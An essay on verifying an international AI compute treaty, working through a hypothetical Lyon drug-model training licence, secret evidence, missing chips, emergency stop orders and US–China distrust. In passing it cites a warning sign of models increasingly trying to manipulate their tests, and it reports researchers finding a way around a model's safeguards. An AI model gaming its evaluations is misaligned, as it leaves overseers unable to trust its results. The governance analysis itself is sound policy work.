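A right to comment on a proposed limit helps researchers fight a bad rule, but it doesn't find a hidden cluster or stop an official from losing an application. No single means does all of this, so the treaty drafts combine several. The argument for combining them has three premises:

1. Each means tends to fail in its own way.
2. Another means can expose that failure or limit the damage.
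3. The checks are independent enough that one person or one fault can't defeat them all.

If these are true, someone can catch a combined system's mistakes, so people have more reason to obey it than a system that relies on a single means.

State control, licences and ledgers can each fail. Police may ignore an illegal computing run by their own country's leading laboratory, a licensing office may delay an application until the company gives up, and a ledger can keep a false entry intact.

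The second premise is usually true. A company that holds the hash of its application can prove that the office delayed it, and an inspector who has a chip sign a random number can expose a false entry. But *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that in AI, improving one check can make another worse. Suppose foreign inspectors ask for fuller records of what a French company's chips did. Those records would also reveal how the company organises its work, so France shares less. The other governments are then less sure that France is complying and ask for more access, which makes France share even less. Better analysis software doesn't break the cycle, because it also extracts more secrets from the same data.

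Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Inspectors would collect only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected side could check what the inspectors took, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

### One ministry with three jobs

The third premise is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose that inspections, licences and ledgers each miss one violation in five. If they fail independently, all three miss the same violation 0.8 per cent of the time. But suppose that one ministry runs the sites, issues the licences and keeps the ledger, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that its minister wants to protect the violator. If she does, she can defeat all three checks at once, so the overall chance of a miss rises to almost 11 per cent. A fourth check inside the same ministry would barely help, because she could defeat that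 too and the chance of a miss would stay above 10 per cent.

The same minister could ruin an honest company by losing its application, entering a later date in the ledger and telling the inspectors to find fault with its building.

Regulators may give way even without an order. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes a scenario in which Chinese regulators do so gradually, allowing some under-reporting on one training run and a rigged test on another, until a laboratory is heading for superintelligence. The paper predicts that regulators would resist better in democracies that separate powers.

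The American arrangement would be less separate than that suggests. The Commerce Department already administers export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, and the three main bills in Congress would put the new regulator there too. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) points out that the commerce secretary can dismiss the centre's leaders at will, and proposes fixed terms, protected funding and compulsory written findings.

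Separate offices aren't independent if one minister can dismiss the head of each. At a minimum, different people should appoint the head of the licensing office and the keeper of the ledger, and the treaty agency should receive a copy of every entry on the day it is made. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the United States nor China has settled institutions for frontier AI. Both could still separate these jobs before any department gets used to doing all of them.

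### The Lyon company applies

The Lyon company wants to train its drug model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that, the run takes 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $694,000.

In a workable mix, nobody who approves the run also certifies that it went as planned.

| | Before the run | During the run | Afterwards |
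|---|---|---|---|
| French government | Confirms that the 1,000 chips are on site | Enforces any order to stop | Prosecutes a violation |
| Licensing office | Decides within 30 days and gives written reasons | Changes the conditions only for a stated cause | Closes the licence |
| Ledger keeper | Dates the application and sends the company a hash | Records chip-hours and changes to the run | Publishes the run's size after a delay |
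| Treaty agency | May object within the same 30 days | Takes readings from its own sensors | Re-runs a sample of the work on site |
| Courts | Order a decision if the office is late | Hear challenges to a pause | Review refusals and penalties |

The company files with the office and the agency on the same day, so neither can deny receiving the application. The office judges the safety plan under French law, and the agency checks only whether the run complies with the treaty. A French court can overturn the office's refusal but has no power over the agency, so the treaty needs a small independent panel to hear appeals against the agency's objections.

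The timing gives inspectors some margin. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips would take 29 days to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. If an inspector found them still training on day 16, she would have almost two weeks to stop the run. To reach the banned level within the licensed period, the company would have to run its chips at 80 per cent of their rated speed, well above what developers normally manage.

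### If the applicant is the army

A French army medical unit might apply for the same run to predict how soldiers would react to nerve agent antidotes, using secret data. The licensing office answers to the government that commands the army, so its approval would not reassure other countries. The treaty agency's decision should therefore override the national licence.

The army could keep its code and data to itself if inspectors could work out the run's maximum size from outside. They would count the chips, time the run and assume that every chip worked at its full rated speed. On that assumption, the chips could have done 2.5 times as much work as the army declared, so a declared run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP might be as large as 1.25 × 10^24, which is over the treaty's limit. A declared run of 4 × 10^23 would stay within the limit even if every chip ran at full speed. The army can therefore cut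 its run by a fifth or let cleared inspectors examine the work.

This method has limits. If the army could use 8-bit numbers, which H100s handle about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the safe figure would fall to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the army wasn't continuing to train an earlier model.

If the army disputes the agency's decision, council members other than France should review it in a closed session with security-cleared experts, then publish the result and the vote. An army that accepts neither option should not get permission.

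### If the refusal rests on secret evidence

Suppose the licensing office refuses a company's application because of an intelligence report that one of its directors plans to sell the model to a weapons laboratory. The office tells the company only that the reason is national security. Publishing the report might expose the informant if it is true, but the company has no way to correct a false report that it hasn't seen.

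The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 raised the same problem. By Rasser's account, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. About a day later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed the controls by letter. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The models were unavailable for 18 days. Rasser points out that even if the government's technical case was sound, nobody independent had checked it.

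In the Lyon case, a court should be able to overrule both the intelligence service and the licensing office. The refusal could stand for 30 days while a judge read the whole file and a security-cleared lawyer argued for the company. The company should get a summary of the file. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that terrorism suspects detained by Britain had to know enough about the allegations to instruct the lawyers who saw the secret evidence on their behalf. By that standard, the Lyon company would probably have to be told that the concern is a planned sale, but not who reported it. The office should also enter a hash of its evidence file in the ledger on the day it refuses, so that it can't quietly add better evidence later.

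A foreign intelligence service may refuse to let a French judge see its report. The office should then have to disregard the report, so France will sometimes ignore a true warning. France can reduce that risk, without relying on the secret report, by requiring every applicant to train at a secure site and get a second permission before the finished model leaves.

### If 60 chips are missing

Suppose that before a training run, an inspector sends a random number to all 1,000 registered chips to be signed, and only 940 return a signature. The physical count should prevail over the ledger, because a ledger is only evidence of where the chips are. But the company shouldn't lose its licence over the mismatch alone, since a clerk may have made a mistake or a hostile official may have added 60 nonexistent chips to the ledger.

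How urgently the police should act depends on what the missing chips could do. At the same speed, 60 chips would take about five days to pass 10^22 FLOP, where approval becomes compulsory, and 16 months to reach the ban at 10^24. But if ten sites had each lost 60 chips, somebody who gathered all 600 could reach the ban in 48 days. The French office might see only a small discrepancy in Lyon, so the treaty agency needs the figures from every site.

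The company should have five days to explain. Meanwhile the police can get a warrant for any building they trace through delivery records, and the agency can check whether other owners report similar losses. If nothing implicates the company, it should be able to go ahead, under closer monitoring, with the 940 chips it has. The run would take about 15 and a half days instead of 14 and a half. If investigators find that the company sold the chips, the office can revoke the licence, and a court should review both that decision and any fine.

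### If an emergency order halts the run

On day six, a laboratory in Seoul finds that drug models trained by a new method are also good at designing nerve agents, and the Lyon company is using that method. This worry has some basis. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that their drug-design software proposed 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours when they set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it.

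If the treaty agency orders the training run to stop, its order should immediately override the licence and any court, because a mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken restart. The company pays about $48,000 a day for idle chips, but it doesn't lose its work because it keeps a saved copy of the half-trained model under seal.

Rasser has proposed a timetable for emergency orders against finished models in the United States. Officials would first take 72 hours to check the claim about a model. He calls this step triage because they would test one specific claim against what they already know about the model. They could then issue a temporary order, but would have to produce independent validation and a written finding within 30 days. The order would lapse if they missed a deadline, and a court could review it.

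For a training run, the agency should pause the work first and justify the pause afterwards. If it waited 72 hours before stopping the Lyon run, the company would complete another fifth of it. The agency should use those 72 hours to show an independent panel that the warning from Seoul applies to this model. The panel could choose something milder than a permanent stop, such as removing data on toxic molecules, testing the model every two days, or letting the run finish but keeping the model on site.

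People who fear superintelligence will dislike having stop orders lapse automatically, since a slow panel could let a dangerous run restart. But without automatic lapse, an agency that has stopped a run has little reason to finish its review. One compromise is to send an unfinished case to the council on day 30. The If Anyone Builds It draft already requires the council to vote on urgent technical changes if it hasn't reached consensus within 24 hours, and the same procedure would settle the Lyon case by day 31. The agency also shouldn't be able to issue a second order on the same evidence.

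All of this requires staff. Rasser writes that the American testing centre has roughly 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. An agency that small would miss its deadlines in an emergency.

### Three ways to set the balance

State control, licences and ledgers can be combined into very different treaties. In a state-heavy mix, inspectors and intelligence services decide most cases. In a licence-heavy mix, inspectors and intelligence services mainly support a licensing office that works by published rules. In a ledger-heavy mix, a developer may start as soon as its declaration matches the records, and auditors look for problems later.

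| | State-heavy | Licence-heavy | Ledger-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick to stop a run, unpredictable in approving one | About a month to approve | Approval within a day, but slow disputes over false entries |
| Secrecy | Rival governments may see code | The licensing office sees code | Little code leaves the site, but records accumulate |
| Fairness | Officials can favour their own country's companies | Reasons and appeals, with more paperwork for small applicants | One test for everyone, with no allowance for unusual cases |
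| Resistance to abuse | Weak if the government itself cheats | Good if courts are independent | Strong against altered entries, weak against entries that were false from the start |
| Dependence on trust | Trust in other countries' officials | Trust in regulators and judges | Trust in chips, keys and sensors |

The ledger-heavy mix's secrecy advantage may shrink. Daley warns that governments have to consider what a rival could infer from stored records with future software as well as today's.

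The licence-heavy mix is best for the Lyon company. The company would wait longer than under a ledger-heavy mix, but a person would have judged its safety plan before training began, and it would get reasons it could contest. For a cheap university run just above 10^22 FLOP, a month's wait is hard to justify, so a ledger-heavy procedure makes more sense. Hidden chips require state control, because no ledger lists them and nobody applies for a licence to use them. A treaty could therefore set a different balance for each of these cases. It would probably have to start with more state control than it will need later, because the instruments for a ledger-heavy mix are still unproven.

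### Audits, brakes and warnings

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit. In the Lyon case, sensors would verify the chip-hours, the company would report them, and auditors would test the report. The audit's independence matters most. The Paris ministry with three jobs could verify and report everything, but its audit of itself would provide very little assurance. The model also covers deployment, which a licence for training alone does not.

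Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would have governments agree on when to brake instead of how fast to go. She once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the money-laundering body. Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on warning signs, such as:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on their own;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
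- a sharp move towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities;
- an unusual rise in the use of compute.

If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would slow or pause specified steps before anyone reached it.

This would make emergency powers much less arbitrary. The Lyon company's licence could state that the run will pause if the half-trained model scores above a set level on a test of designing poisons, so the company would know in advance what could stop it. But most of the signs have no obvious numerical measure. A chip ledger can show a rise in compute, but to measure how much research AI does on its own, somebody has to work inside the laboratory and decide what counts as research, and American and Chinese laboratories would have good reason to count differently. Wagman's brakes therefore need something like Martin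 and Kelly's audits.

Daley examines a more limited treaty, under which the United States and China would only have to declare and monitor training runs above a threshold. National law would make laboratories and cloud companies keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories. Such a treaty would need less justification than a cap because it involves much less authority, but nobody could use it to refuse permission for the Lyon run. It would only warn other countries of a dangerous run. Daley thinks the treaty is plausible only while neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent, because a leader who expected that would have no reason to give warning.

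### Whether a mix can survive great-power rivalry

Sceptics think this balance is irrelevant. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) predicts that Beijing would sign an agreement and cheat. American companies would mostly comply, because courts and officials enforce treaties at home, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese organisations did not. On this view, a domestic law implementing the treaty would make it more one-sided.

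Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that the talks would get that far. He sees no shared sense of threat like the one that followed the Cuban missile crisis, and little interest in formal agreements. He also recalls that in talks on conventional weapons China always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Countries could use the same tactic when negotiating a compute threshold, because a country with few chips and efficient algorithms gives up less under a low limit than one with many chips.

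The distrust is mutual. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China's rise.

The recent history of arms control supports the sceptics. Uppsala University (2026) counts no new verified agreements in the 2000s. It argues that such agreements need mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable, and it says that this moment has passed. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

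Wagman replies that the two powers don't need to trust each other if cheating is likely enough to be detected, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is in each side's interest. Cold War experience gives this some support. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Under the 1987 missile treaty, which had inspectors, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles within the three years allowed. Relations were also improving at the time, so inspections can't fully explain that treaty's success.

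Dodge and Hochberg are right that domestic law would bind the United States more tightly than China. So American security can't depend on Chinese courts, and foreign inspectors must be able to count the chips in China themselves. The two countries could also declare their chips in stages, starting with a tenth and waiting for the other's inspectors to confirm the count before declaring more. A country that was cheated early would then have given up little.

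Inspectors would have to be fast as well as thorough. Suppose they and the intelligence services have a 2 per cent chance each day of finding a hidden training run. At the speeds used above, 400 chips need 72 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which gives a 77 per cent chance of finding the run in time. Ten thousand chips need only three days, and the chance falls to 6 per cent. A large cluster is easier to spot, but the daily chance would have to be nearly 40 per cent to bring the overall chance back to 77 per cent. Inspectors therefore have to find large clusters while their owners are still assembling them.

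Governments, not engineers, also have to decide how much risk of cheating is acceptable. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley expects opponents of a compute treaty to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. He recommends joint tests, using methods agreed beforehand, to find out what monitoring can detect and what information it reveals. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban, so AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

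Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become possible only in a crisis. Governments would then have to use whatever already worked, which is a reason to begin the tests now. Each country could start by hiding a few hundred of its own chips and sending its own inspectors to look for them. If the inspectors kept failing, the sceptics would be right about a cap, though a duty to declare the largest runs might still be worth having.
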